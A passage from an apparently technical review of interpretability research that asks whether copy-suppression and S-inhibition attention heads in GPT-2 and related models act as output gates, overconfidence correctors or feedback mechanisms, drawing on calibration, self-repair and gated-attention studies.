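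We don't fully know what triggers copy suppression. The predicted word's unembedding vector alone explains only 25% of the head's effect, and the component perpendicular to it might contain information about context or role. The keys also contain some information from the surrounding text. But McDougall and colleagues closed much of the gap by adding related word forms and a correction for each token, neither of which relates to what the task requires. The remaining errors also looked like missed cases of ordinary copy suppression. A hidden role signal is possible, but nothing so far points to one. McDougall and colleagues say they can't explain exactly when copy suppression switches on or how strong it will be in a given context, which a theory of gating would have to specify.

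Suppression late in a model can also help with the task. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the same kind of sentence in Pythia, a family of models trained for research. In the 160-million-parameter version, head L8H9 gives 93% of its attention at the last word to the second "John" and strongly lowers John's logit. When they replaced the head's output with an average, Mary's lead over John fell by 2.66 logits, and the model ranked Mary above John in only 78% of cases. The head suppresses the wrong name, as an output gate should. But Dahiya and Blondin selected it because it helps the model favor Mary, and they did not establish that a prediction of "John" triggers it, so it may work differently from L10H7.

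Heads that respond to negation come closer to task-controlled suppression. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 models on pairs of questions with and without a negation. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the researchers selected five heads and replaced their outputs on the negated question with their outputs on the version without negation. This shifted the gap between the original answer and the alternative by 21.4% on a normalised scale, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads. In a smaller model, the shift was 29.5%, compared with 12.0% for random sets.

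One of the five heads, L31H13, looks a little like a copy-suppression head. When the researchers restored only what it took from the answer's own words, the original answer became about 14% more likely and the alternative slightly less likely. Adding a negation changes which answer is correct, so these heads' output does vary with the task, but they might be reacting to a change in the model's prediction rather than to the negation itself. McDougall and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison for L10H7. It would require two texts in which the model predicts the same repeated word equally strongly, but only one of which calls for the repeat. If L10H7 suppressed the word equally in both, the model's prediction would be enough to describe what triggers the head. If it suppressed only the unwanted repeat, there would be a reason to look for a task signal in the perpendicular component.

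## The case that copy suppression corrects overconfidence

L10H7 suppresses a word because the model is already predicting it, whether or not the task calls for that word. This behaviour fits a component that corrects overconfidence better than it fits an output gate. Wang and colleagues guessed in 2022 that the negative name movers help GPT-2 small hedge its predictions. McDougall and colleagues later measured how L10H7 affects the model's confidence and discussed why training might produce such a head.

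### Why hedging can pay

Training adjusts a language model to reduce its cross-entropy loss, which at each position is

loss = −log p(next word)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Suppose the model has narrowed the next word down to two candidates, and its favourite turns out to be right 90% of the time.

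| Probability of the favourite | Loss when it is right | Loss when it is wrong | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |

Giving the favourite a probability of 99% instead of 90% lowers the loss by about 0.10 when the favourite is right and raises it by 2.30 when the favourite is wrong. If the favourite is right nine times out of ten, a component that moved the model from 99% to 90% would make the prediction worse in those nine cases but still lower the average loss. Moving the probability below 90% would start to raise the average loss again, because it is lowest when the probability matches how often the favourite is right.

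In the isolated circuit, the two negative name movers cut Mary's lead over John from 4.07 to 3.10 logits. If we ignore all other words, this raises the loss by about 0.03 when "Mary" is right and lowers it by about 0.94 when "John" is right. The two heads would therefore lower the average loss if predictions like this one were wrong more than about 3% of the time. In the test sentences "Mary" is always right, so only the increase in loss shows up there.

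### Entropy and calibration

Entropy measures how spread out a prediction is:

H = −Σₜ p(t) log p(t)

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one word and highest when all words are equally likely. McDougall and colleagues computed the entropy of GPT-2 small's final prediction with and without each attention head's direct contribution. Most heads lowered the entropy, as one might expect, since the model's job is to narrow down what comes next. L10H7 raised it and stood out most, and L11H10 and L8H10 were also noticeable.

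Higher entropy is an improvement only if the model was too confident before. A calibration curve shows whether it was by plotting how often predictions come true against the probability the model gave them. If words the model gives an 80% probability appear only 70% of the time, the model is overconfident. McDougall and colleagues reduced the curve to a single number by measuring how closely its deviation from perfect calibration resembles the deviation of a model that is always certain. The number is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for constant certainty. By this measure, most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, but L10H7, L11H10 and L8H10 make it less so.

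McDougall and colleagues write that removing L10H7's direct effect takes the model from net overconfidence to net underconfidence, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the result. Removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident, and the entropy result also suggests this, because predictions are more concentrated without L10H7. Perhaps they meant that the model is overconfident without the head and slightly underconfident with it. Either way, they claim that one head out of 144 can switch the model between net overconfidence and net underconfidence. That would be a large effect, but its direction needs checking before anyone relies on it.

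L8H10 is a surprising member of this group because it is one of the four S-inhibition heads in the sentence about Mary and John. In that role, it works mainly by changing where the name movers attend, whereas the entropy and calibration measurements include only a head's direct contribution to the logits. L8H10 is also the only head in the first nine layers with a sizeable direct effect on the loss. So it probably does two different things, and its effect on confidence doesn't mean that steering the name movers is a form of hedging.

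How often a head helps or hurts is further evidence of whether it corrects overconfidence. A head that hedges against a top prediction that is usually right should make the output slightly worse in many cases and much better in a few. L10H7 partly fits this pattern. Half of its benefit comes from 5% of cases, but it helps slightly more often than it hurts. L8H10 fits better, since it makes the prediction worse in most cases but still lowers the loss on average. The same is true of L9H5, which isn't one of the negative heads.

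This evidence doesn't show that L10H7's function is to reduce overconfidence. A head that lowers the probability of one of the model's top candidates will usually spread out the prediction, whatever its function, so the entropy result adds little to what the mechanism already implies. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on calibration may be incidental, in which case they say "copy-suppression heads" would be a better name than "calibration heads".

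### Three theories of why the heads form

McDougall and colleagues offer three theories of why training produces negative heads, and describe all of them as speculative.

According to the overconfidence theory, the heads form because extreme confidence has diminishing returns. Once the model is nearly certain of a word, raising that word's logit further barely reduces the loss if the word is right but increases it a lot if the word is wrong.

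Most words become more likely to appear again once a text has used them. Under the naive copying theory, early heads might learn to exploit this crudely by promoting any word that has already appeared, and negative heads would then form to counteract this promotion.

GPT-2 uses the same vectors to read tokens and to score predictions. A token's vector matches itself well, so unless something intervenes, the model tends to predict that the current token will repeat immediately. The tied embeddings theory is that negative heads might form to cancel this tendency.

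| Theory | Evidence for it | Weakness | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | The entropy and calibration results | The other theories predict these results too | Look at the texts where the head helps most, especially while it is forming, and check whether the model was almost certain of a wrong word |
| Naive copying | Cases like "All's fair in love and love" | Examples from the finished model don't show how the head arose | Check, in copies of the model saved during training, whether negative heads appear at the same time as copying by other heads |
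| Tied embeddings | The strongest negative heads they found are in GPT-2 small and similar models with tied embeddings | Models without tied embeddings also have negative heads | Check whether tokens usually attend to themselves early in training |

L10H7 suppresses function words least, and McDougall and colleagues conclude that this exception is compatible with all three theories. It fits the naive copying theory because one appearance of "the" is little evidence of whether it will appear again, so there is no naive copying to suppress. Function words also tend to have shorter unembedding vectors in GPT-2 small. The model may therefore predict them less confidently, which would fit the overconfidence theory, and their vectors have smaller dot products with themselves, which would fit the tied embeddings theory.

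The evidence from L10H7's weights is more useful against the tied embeddings theory, at least as a description of the trained head. A head that cancels immediate repetition should attend to the word the model has just processed, but L10H7 attends to earlier copies of the word the model is about to predict. At "and", for example, it attends back to "love". L10H7 could still have started out cancelling immediate repetition and changed later in training.

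The overconfidence theory is harder to separate from the naive copying theory, because a model that copies too readily will be overconfident about repeated words. The two theories differ on moderate predictions. If the model gives a repeated word a probability of 40% when 20% would be right, naive copying is a sufficient reason to lower it, but 40% is far below the range of diminishing returns that the overconfidence theory relies on. The criteria McDougall and colleagues used to count cases of copy suppression required only that the repeated word be among the model's ten most likely predictions, so those cases don't show whether near-certainty matters.

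The reason a head formed can also differ from the main way it reduces the loss in the trained model. McDougall and colleagues give the example of L10H7's suppression of related words, such as "prison" after "prisons", which may have developed after the head formed. Whether L10H7 is an output gate is a question about the trained model, so knowing why the head formed would not settle it. A head that formed to curb overconfidence could in principle have later come to work as a gate.

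### When the name movers are gone

Experiments that remove other heads are more informative about what the negative heads do now. Removing all three name movers barely reduces Mary's lead over John because later parts of the model compensate, which researchers call self-repair.

Negative heads contribute to self-repair by suppressing less when we remove an earlier component. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this "anti-erasure" in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They illustrate it with an early component that adds x to a word's logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If we remove the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x.

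To find out how much of the repair in the IOI task comes from the negative heads, McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later component c contributed to Mary's lead before the removal (x_c) and after it (y_c). The component's share of the repair is

(y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the components after the name movers. L10H7 and L11H10 together account for 39%. Nearly all of this is copy suppression, since the two heads hardly prefer Mary to John once they no longer receive the name movers' output.

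Backup name movers account for part of the rest. The name movers' output makes negative heads attend more to "Mary" and backup heads attend less to it. Without the name movers, the negative heads therefore suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads promote it more.

The two kinds of head also seem to respond to different parts of the name movers' output. Strengthening only the part that directly predicts "Mary" makes the negative heads attend more to that name, but McDougall and colleagues found that the same change did not produce the expected drop in the backup heads' attention. Removing that part from the backup heads' input also made little difference to most of them, so they must rely on some other signal from the name movers.

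The model never loses its name movers in normal use, so training did not directly reward either kind of head for repairing that loss, and self-repair should not be treated as their purpose. For the negative heads, the repair happens because they suppress less when the copying that triggers them is removed.

### The same feedback in other models

At least one model besides GPT-2 small has components that counteract a strong prediction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. When they replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer often partly compensated, which they called the Hydra effect.

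They also found that late MLP layers tend to lower the logit of the model's top prediction, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes it is removed. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between them changed with depth, and when layer 23 of 32 was removed, almost all of the response came from the MLP layers.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages the other parts to compensate. This experiment also ruled out that explanation, because the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that even without dropout, training might occasionally break parts of a network, which would have a similar effect.

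The late MLP layers look like good candidates for correcting overconfidence, but the experiment couldn't show that they do because it used facts the model gets right, where lowering the top prediction brought no benefit. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the effect recalibrates the model over a wider range of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda tested self-repair on ordinary text by removing one head at a time in several families of models. In Pythia-1B, which they ran on a million tokens, later components partly made up for the loss of many heads, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the later components overcorrected, and the right word ended up with a higher logit than before the head was removed.

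Some of the repair involved no response from any head or neuron. The final layer norm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually reduces that length, which makes all the remaining logits slightly larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect on average, though they call the figure a rough indication.

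They favour a broader account, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which the residual stream holds a guess about the next word and many layers act to reduce its error. As evidence, they cite a head in GPT-2 Medium, L21H1, that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if its work were already done. They also found that backup name movers copy names in ordinary text, so these heads do not serve only as backups.

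Copy suppression fits this picture well, since L10H7 reads a provisional prediction and revises it. The S-inhibition heads don't fit it, and Rushing and Nanda cite them as evidence against the hypothesis because they belong to a circuit in which particular heads do particular jobs in a fixed order. If that is right, the two kinds of suppression in GPT-2 small differ in function as well as location. S-inhibition heads supply information that the name movers need to find the answer, while copy-suppression heads adjust an answer that already exists.

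### What feedback means for the gate

Within limits, the more strongly the name movers promote "Mary", the more L10H7 attends to that name and lowers its logit. This works like negative feedback, in which a component's output reduces whatever triggers it, as with a thermostat.

An output gate works differently, because the signal that controls it is separate from the content it lets through. In Frank and Badre's model, the colour of the box would still favour the shape or the orientation even if the network had failed to store the shape. L10H7 has no separate control signal of this kind, as far as the experiments show.

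The two negative heads also interact in a way that fits a correction better than a gate. L10H7 normally leaves L11H10 little to suppress. If an experimenter hides L10H7's output from L11H10 but keeps its direct effect on the logits, both heads should suppress the same word at nearly full strength. McDougall and colleagues found that this intervention makes the model's predictions slightly worse on average, so there seems to be a right amount of suppression. If the heads were gates meant to block the word, the extra suppression should do no harm.

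This is a good argument against calling L10H7 a gate, but it isn't conclusive. The name movers influence L10H7 partly through an unidentified signal other than the prediction itself. L10H7 could also provide feedback and still act as a gate if the task changed how strongly it responds to a given prediction.

### Erasing, turning down and suppressing repeats

A component can cancel earlier output for reasons unrelated to confidence. In GELU-4L, the four-layer model in which direct logit attribution was misleading about the head L0H2, that head's output stays in the residual stream through the next layer. Six heads in layer 2 then write almost exactly its negative, removing about 90% of it. Subtracting L0H2's output from the value inputs of these six heads mostly stops the erasure, so they do respond to L0H2. But L0H2 seems to carry information about position, and erasing it probably helps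 by freeing space for later layers.

Many newer models do something similar on a larger scale. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what successive layers write in seven model families. In five, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs is typically between −0.15 and −0.3, whereas unrelated vectors would score close to 0. Doubling one layer's contribution made the next layer oppose it more strongly, so this too is a form of feedback.

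The reversal is selective. In the directions where a layer writes most, the next layer tends either to cancel almost all of that contribution or to strengthen it by about half. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, though they did not test this directly.

These results make it less surprising that a trained model contains parts that work against each other, but they are only indirect evidence about L10H7. GPT-2 is one of the two families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the effect. In the other families, the effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and comes mainly from the MLP layers, whereas L10H7 is an attention head near the end. Patrawala and colleagues compared the directions in which whole layers write, and did not measure whether the model's confidence matched its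 accuracy.

Some individual neurons act more like L10H7. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often do much of the repair. In Pythia-160M, these neurons typically lowered the right word's logit, and lowered it less after an earlier head was removed. The neurons responsible varied between texts, and none was among the top ten for more than 16% of tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link to the "suppression neurons" that Gurnee and colleagues described in 2024, which lower the probabilities of related tokens. L10H7 covers nearly the whole vocabulary by itself because it can pick out the word to suppress from the text, while a neuron's output always points in the same direction.

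If the only aim were to make the model less confident, it would be simpler to divide all the logits by the same number greater than one, which spreads out the probabilities without changing their order. A component could do this by lengthening the residual stream without favouring any word, because the final layer norm would then shrink every logit. Such a component could correct overconfidence about any prediction without detecting which word the model favoured.

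L10H7 can lower "love" enough for "war" to overtake it, which no uniform scaling could do. But it suppresses a word by attending to an earlier copy of it or of a closely related word, so it has nothing suitable to attend to when the model is too sure of a word that the text has not yet used. In the Honus Wagner prompt, for example, "baseball" does not appear, so a head like L10H7 could not suppress that prediction, although the late MLP layers could. L10H7 therefore corrects overconfidence about repeated words, which is close to its role in the naive copying theory.

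## Whether the arithmetic of suppression is that of a gate

Gates in neural networks usually multiply stored content by a computed number between 0 and 1, so that 0 hides the content and 1 lets it through. In GPT-2 small, S-inhibition heads instead change where the name movers attend, and L10H7 adds a vector that lowers a word's logit. If a gate has to multiply, neither kind of head is a gate, whatever controls it.

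### Gates built on purpose

The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps its memory in a cell c. At step t it computes an output gate o from the current input x and its own previous output h:

oₜ = σ(W xₜ + R hₜ₋₁ + b)

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Each entry of the cell has its own gate value. The cell keeps its content while the gate is closed, so the network can use it later.

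Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a similar gate to transformers:

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(X W_θ)

In the version that worked best, Y is what a head has read from earlier tokens, X is the residual stream at the current token (after normalisation), and W_θ is a learned matrix. The gate therefore depends on the current token, as a query does.

Qiu and colleagues compared more than 30 variants in models with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active per token) and 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives results for the larger models after training on 400 billion tokens. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

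| Gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.026 |
| On the keys | 6.016 |
| On the queries | 5.981 |
| On the values | 5.820 |
| On the attention output, one number per entry | 5.761 |
| On the attention output, one number per head | 5.792 |
| On the attention output, the same for every input | 5.917 |
| On the attention output, restricted to between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 |
| On the attention output, added instead of multiplied | 5.821 |

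Spending the extra parameters on more heads or experts lowered perplexity less, to 5.953 at best. The best gate averaged 0.116, so it was mostly closed. Qiu and colleagues credit the gains to this sparsity and to the non-linear step that the gate adds between a head's value and output matrices. Later models have adopted the design. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) mentions output gates in the full-attention layers of Qwen3.5.

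Adding a vector gave a smaller gain, as the last row shows, but this alone doesn't show that a gate ought to multiply, because the additive gate also used a different activation function, SiLU, which has no upper limit. When Qiu and colleagues gave the multiplying gate the same function, its perplexity was 5.822, practically the same as for adding, though it still did better on three of the four benchmarks they list for both. Multiplying seems to have some advantage, but much of the difference in gains may come from the sigmoid's limited range.

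### Redirecting, subtracting and scaling

An example with invented numbers shows how the operations differ. Suppose a head attends to only two words, with attention scores of 2 and 1, and each unit of attention adds 4 logits to the word it lands on. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the words receive 2.92 and 1.08 logits. Several operations could reduce the second word's logits to about 0.07.

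| Operation | First word | Second word | Odds of first over second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.92 | 1.08 | 6 to 1 |
| Redirect: lower the second attention score by 3 | 3.93 | 0.07 | 47 to 1 |
| Subtract: take 1.01 off the second logit | 2.92 | 0.07 | 17 to 1 |
| Scale: multiply the head's whole output by 0.065 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 1.1 to 1 |

S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention, which raises the first word's logit as much as it lowers the second's. L10H7 subtracts from the second word's logit and leaves the first word's unchanged. Scaling almost completely silences the head it acts on and leaves the model with hardly any preference between the two words.

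Scaling is the only operation in the table that literally multiplies by a gate value, and it is the least selective. Qiu and colleagues' gate with one number per head works this way, so it can scale two heads differently but not two words that the same head has read. An LSTM would put the two items in separate cell entries and multiply only the second by 0.065, which gives 2.92 and 0.07. Subtraction gives the same result here, so we can't tell from the outcome of a single case which of the two operations produced it.

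### Redirection as a gate with a rescaling

Lowering an attention score by 3 multiplies that word's term in the softmax by e⁻³, or about 0.05. Redirection therefore contains a multiplication, followed by a step that makes the weights add up to one again. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, states the general relation as a short lemma. If aⱼ are a head's attention weights, vⱼ the values it reads and gⱼ a separate gate for each word, then

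Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ vⱼ = Z Σⱼ ãⱼ vⱼ,  where Z = Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ and ãⱼ = aⱼ gⱼ / Z

The left side describes a head with a gate on every word, and the right side describes the same head with its attention redirected and its output then scaled by Z. In the example, gates of 1 and 0.05 give 2.92 and 0.05 logits, and Z is 0.74. Dividing these logits by Z gives 3.93 and 0.07, the logits from redirection alone.

So the S-inhibition heads in effect multiply a name mover's attention to "John" by a gate, then rescale the weights so that the attention removed from "John" goes to the other words. An LSTM's output gate doesn't rescale, so closing one entry doesn't enlarge the others.

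The rescaling affects whether a gate helps in training. Wang (2026) trained models of 10 to 350 million parameters and found that gates on the values lowered the loss. Gates that acted only on the attention weights, with the rescaling left in, opened almost fully during training and brought no benefit, probably because ordinary attention can already redirect and another way to redirect adds nothing.

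What plain softmax attention can't do directly is output nothing. Unwanted attention usually goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink, and trained models keep that token's value vector small. If we add a third item to the example, with a score of 5 and no content, the two words fall to 0.19 and 0.07, just as they did under scaling. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves the equivalence for a sink with a learned score b and no content. The sink multiplies every other attention weight by the same gate value,

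g = σ(log Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − b)

where sⱼ are the ordinary attention scores.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the attention sink, the attention that an ordinary model puts on the first token, as an implicit gating factor of this kind. If that is right, a model with an explicit gate should rely less on the sink. In Qiu and colleagues' models, the best gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise found that sinks disappeared when each head had a gate that depended on the current input, but not when the gate was fixed.

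Redirecting attention can therefore scale a head's whole output or pick out one word, depending on where the attention goes. In the sentence about Mary and John, it goes mostly to Mary. This still seems to be gating, even though the multiplication happens inside a softmax.

### Whether subtraction can do a gate's work

Subtraction is harder to defend as gating. A gate value of 0 hides any content, however strong, while a fixed subtraction removes the same amount each time, so a strong prediction remains and a weak one ends up lower than if nothing had promoted it.

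Costa, Shillingford and colleagues (2017), in *Cortical microcircuits as gated-recurrent neural networks*, built a network that has to live with this problem. They started from the observation that inhibitory neurons, to a first approximation, subtract from the activity of other neurons instead of multiplying it. Their version of the LSTM, the subLSTM, has the output gate

hₜ = σ(cₜ) − oₜ

If σ(c) is 0.9, subtracting a gate value of 0.9 gives zero, which closes the gate exactly. If σ(c) is only 0.4, subtracting the same value gives −0.5, which is a new signal. Costa and colleagues therefore say that inhibition has to match excitation closely, and cite evidence that it does in the cortex.

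They describe the subLSTM's performance as similar to that of an ordinary LSTM, which is fair for small networks but less so for large ones. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, the subLSTM's perplexity was 222.80 against the LSTM's 215.93 with 10 hidden units, and 76.17 against 64.34 with 650. The subLSTM's input gate also subtracts, so the output gate may not account for the whole gap. Still, the subLSTM learned both tasks it was given, so subtraction can evidently do much of what a gate does.

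L10H7 comes closer to matching than a fixed subtraction would, because it attends more to a word when the model predicts that word more strongly. If a prediction adds x logits and the head takes off a constant share k of them, what remains is

x − kx = (1 − k)x

which is the same as multiplying by a gate value of 1 − k. Proportional subtraction and multiplication are one operation.

The evidence that L10H7 behaves like this is partial. When McDougall and colleagues strengthened the prediction of "Mary" in the head's query, its attention score for the name rose, whether or not they held the layer norm fixed. But this doesn't show that suppression is proportional to the strength of the prediction. It probably isn't, because softmax caps the attention a head can give a word, which limits how much the head can subtract.

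The next table compares a gate that halves its input with two kinds of subtraction. The last column shows a hypothetical head that can subtract at most 3 logits. Its attention score for a word rises one for one with the prediction of that word, and it gives the word half its attention when the prediction reaches 3 logits.

| Prediction (logits) | Left by a gate of 0.5 | Left by subtracting 1.5 | Left by the imaginary head |
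|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.19 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.14 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 10.5 | 9.00 |

For predictions between 1 and 6 logits, the hypothetical head removes between 36% and 55% of the prediction, which roughly approximates the gate. At 12 logits it removes only 25%, and the share keeps falling as the prediction grows. A head of this kind therefore removes the smallest share of the prediction when the model is most confident, which fits poorly with both the gate description and the idea that the head's purpose is to curb extreme confidence.

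It is unclear where L10H7's own limit lies. McDougall and colleagues report how its attention responds to a stronger prediction, but not what share of the prediction it removes at each strength. The amount removed is also unlikely to be strictly proportional to the prediction's strength, for two reasons. Layer norm rescales the residual stream before the head reads it, so the head responds to the prediction's size relative to the rest of the stream, not its absolute size. When the predicted word's unembedding vector alone sets the attention, it accounts for only a quarter of the head's effect.

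In the sentence about Mary and John, the two negative heads together reduce Mary's lead by about 24% in the isolated circuit, which would correspond to a gate value of 0.76. A gate with that value is still a gate in the engineer's sense, since a sigmoid can take any value between 0 and 1. But such a gate does less, and when Qiu and colleagues restricted theirs to values between 0.5 and 1, it lost about half of its benefit.

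The objection to subtraction also depends on what we take the content to be. It applies if the content is what later heads read from the residual stream, where contributions add up. It has much less force if the content is the probability that the model finally outputs, because subtracting a fixed amount from a word's logit multiplies its odds by a fixed number. Subtracting 1.01, as in the first example, multiplies the word's odds against any other word by 0.36, whether the prediction was weak or strong. The final softmax then rescales the result, just as it does in redirection. A very confident prediction still survives. With only two candidates, 99% becomes about 97%.

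### A definition that ignores the operation

Someone who defines gating by its function can ignore most of this. The definition Soni and colleagues use doesn't mention multiplication, and the output gate in their trained transformers works by redirection. The 2020 primer *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* similarly defines gating as controlling the flow of information "without necessarily distorting its content", and lists several gating mechanisms in the brain, including inhibitory neurons.

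The primer does distinguish attention from gating in one way that would exclude redirection, which is that attention is normalised and therefore often has a single focus, whereas gates can open or close for all neurons alike. Attention sinks blur this distinction, because a head can send its attention to a position that contributes little or nothing to its output, and so shut out all the other positions at once.

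The functional definition seems better here. The term "output gate", as applied to these heads, comes from theories of the brain, and requiring gates to multiply would exclude the subtractive inhibition that Costa and colleagues consider typical of cortical circuits. On the functional definition, the arithmetic doesn't rule out calling the S-inhibition heads the controller of a gate.

A functional definition does less to support calling L10H7 a gate, because it still requires control over what gets used, even though it doesn't require multiplication. After L10H7 has acted on the sentence about Mary and John, "Mary" is still the answer. On ordinary text, the head can change which of two close candidates ranks higher, as it may with "love" and "war". Whether that counts as control depends on what sets the strength of the suppression, which the arithmetic doesn't show.

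## Whether the suppression follows what the task requires

An output gate should suppress an item when the task calls for a different one, and let the same item through when the task changes. The cleanest test is to keep a text fixed, change only what the model has to do with it, and see whether the suppression also changes without any intervention. If a researcher redirects a head's attention and the answers improve, that shows that later parts of the model respond to the head, but not that the head changes its own behavior with the task.

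### A second task for the same heads

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick compared two tasks in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-2 Medium because GPT-2 small did badly on the second task. In GPT-2 Medium, they first found a version of the circuit for the sentences about Mary and John, with L12H3, L13H4 and L13H13 as its inhibition heads. The model preferred the right name in all 1,000 test sentences.

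Each prompt in the second task, Colored Objects, contains one worked example, then a list of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and a question about the colour of one of them. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but it was correct only 49.6% of the time.

The two circuits together contain 32 heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. The researchers counted only the most important 2% of heads, so this figure depends on that cut-off. Some pairs of tasks overlap less. Of the 18 components in the circuit for choosing a possible end year for an event, only 4 also belonged to the Colored Objects circuit, and 3 to the circuit for names.

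The few heads that differ include the ones that matter most for gating. In Colored Objects, three "content gatherer" heads (L11H6, L11H7 and L12H15) replace the inhibition heads. At the end of the prompt, they attend mainly to the object in the question and pass this information to the queries of the mover heads, the counterparts of the name movers. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the chance level for three colours. Blocking the same attention in randomly chosen heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

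The content gatherers therefore do much of the job of an output gate's control signal. Two prompts with the same list but different questions need different colours, and these heads pass the difference between the questions to the heads that read the list. The model looks up a colour by its object, much as the small transformers looked up a symbol by its register. However, the content gatherers direct the movers towards one item instead of suppressing the others, and the model's accuracy suggests that they don't direct them reliably.

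The inhibition heads fail the same test. For path patching, the researchers paired each prompt with one that differed only in which object the question was about. If the inhibition heads reflected the question, inserting their output from the paired prompt should have reduced the right colour's lead. Instead, the lead grew by 1 to 3%. The heads attended to the listed colours and to the answer from the worked example, but did not favour the wrong colours over the right one. The researchers suggest that information about the question arrives too late. The order of the layers supports this, since the content gatherers are in layers 11 and 12 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13.

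### Setting the heads by hand

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick then forced the inhibition heads to do what the task required. They made the three heads attend equally to the two wrong colours at the end of each prompt. They did the same with L19H1, the one negative head they had found active in the circuit for names.

| Heads with attention set by hand | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
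| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| The three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

The intervention introduced no new mistakes. The inhibition heads worked mainly through the mover heads, as they do with names. The movers' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. L12H3 also lowers the logits of the words it attends to, but by too little to explain the gain.

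This is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads is general, because it works for colours as well as names. But it gives no evidence that the model uses the link to follow the question, because the researchers knew the answers and pointed the heads at the other two colours themselves, much as they later supplied the right position in the shopping-list experiment. Without this intervention, the same heads, given the same list, spread their attention over all three colours.

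### A negative head that demotes the subject

In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers attend to "Mary", the right answer, and lower its score, whereas L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium attends to the second "John" and lowers the score of that wrong answer. In path patching, L19H1 contributed more to the lead of "Mary" over "John" than any other head.

L19H1 does very little on Colored Objects. It is what researchers call a "parked" head, giving most of its attention to the first token of the prompt and typically less than 5% to the listed colours and the answer from the worked example.

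When a head suppresses the wrong name in one task but is inactive in another, the difference could come from the text just as easily as from the task, because the two tasks differ in almost all their words. For example, the sentences about names always repeat the giver's name, while the list mentions each colour only once. L19H1 is also inactive in the colour task even though it could help there, since forcing it to attend to the wrong colours raised accuracy by more than 28 percentage points.

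The researchers traced L19H1's attention to L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9, a mostly different set of heads from those that guide the movers. A gate needs this property, which L10H7 seems to lack. They speculate that the larger model can control copying and suppression separately, whereas in GPT-2 small both kinds of head attend to "Mary". Separate control would allow the model to suppress one name while copying another, but it doesn't show that the control depends on who gives and who receives.

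### Sentences that repeat both names

In the standard sentences, the giver is always the repeated name, so a head that responds to repetition behaves the same as one that responds to the role of giver. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) separates these two possibilities in GPT-2 small with prompts that also repeat the right answer. DoubleIO prompts insert "Mary was happy" before the sentence in which John gives the drink, and TripleIO prompts add another sentence about Mary sitting on a bench.

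In the original account of the circuit, the model discards every repeated name. In DoubleIO, this would leave no name to output. In TripleIO, the researchers expected the model to give the wrong answer, assuming that it suppresses the most frequent name. If the heads instead followed the names' roles, the additions should make no difference, because John is still the giver. The table shows the logit difference between Mary and John, averaged over 200 prompts of each kind.

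| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit in isolation | Circuit with connections from every repeated name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.48 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

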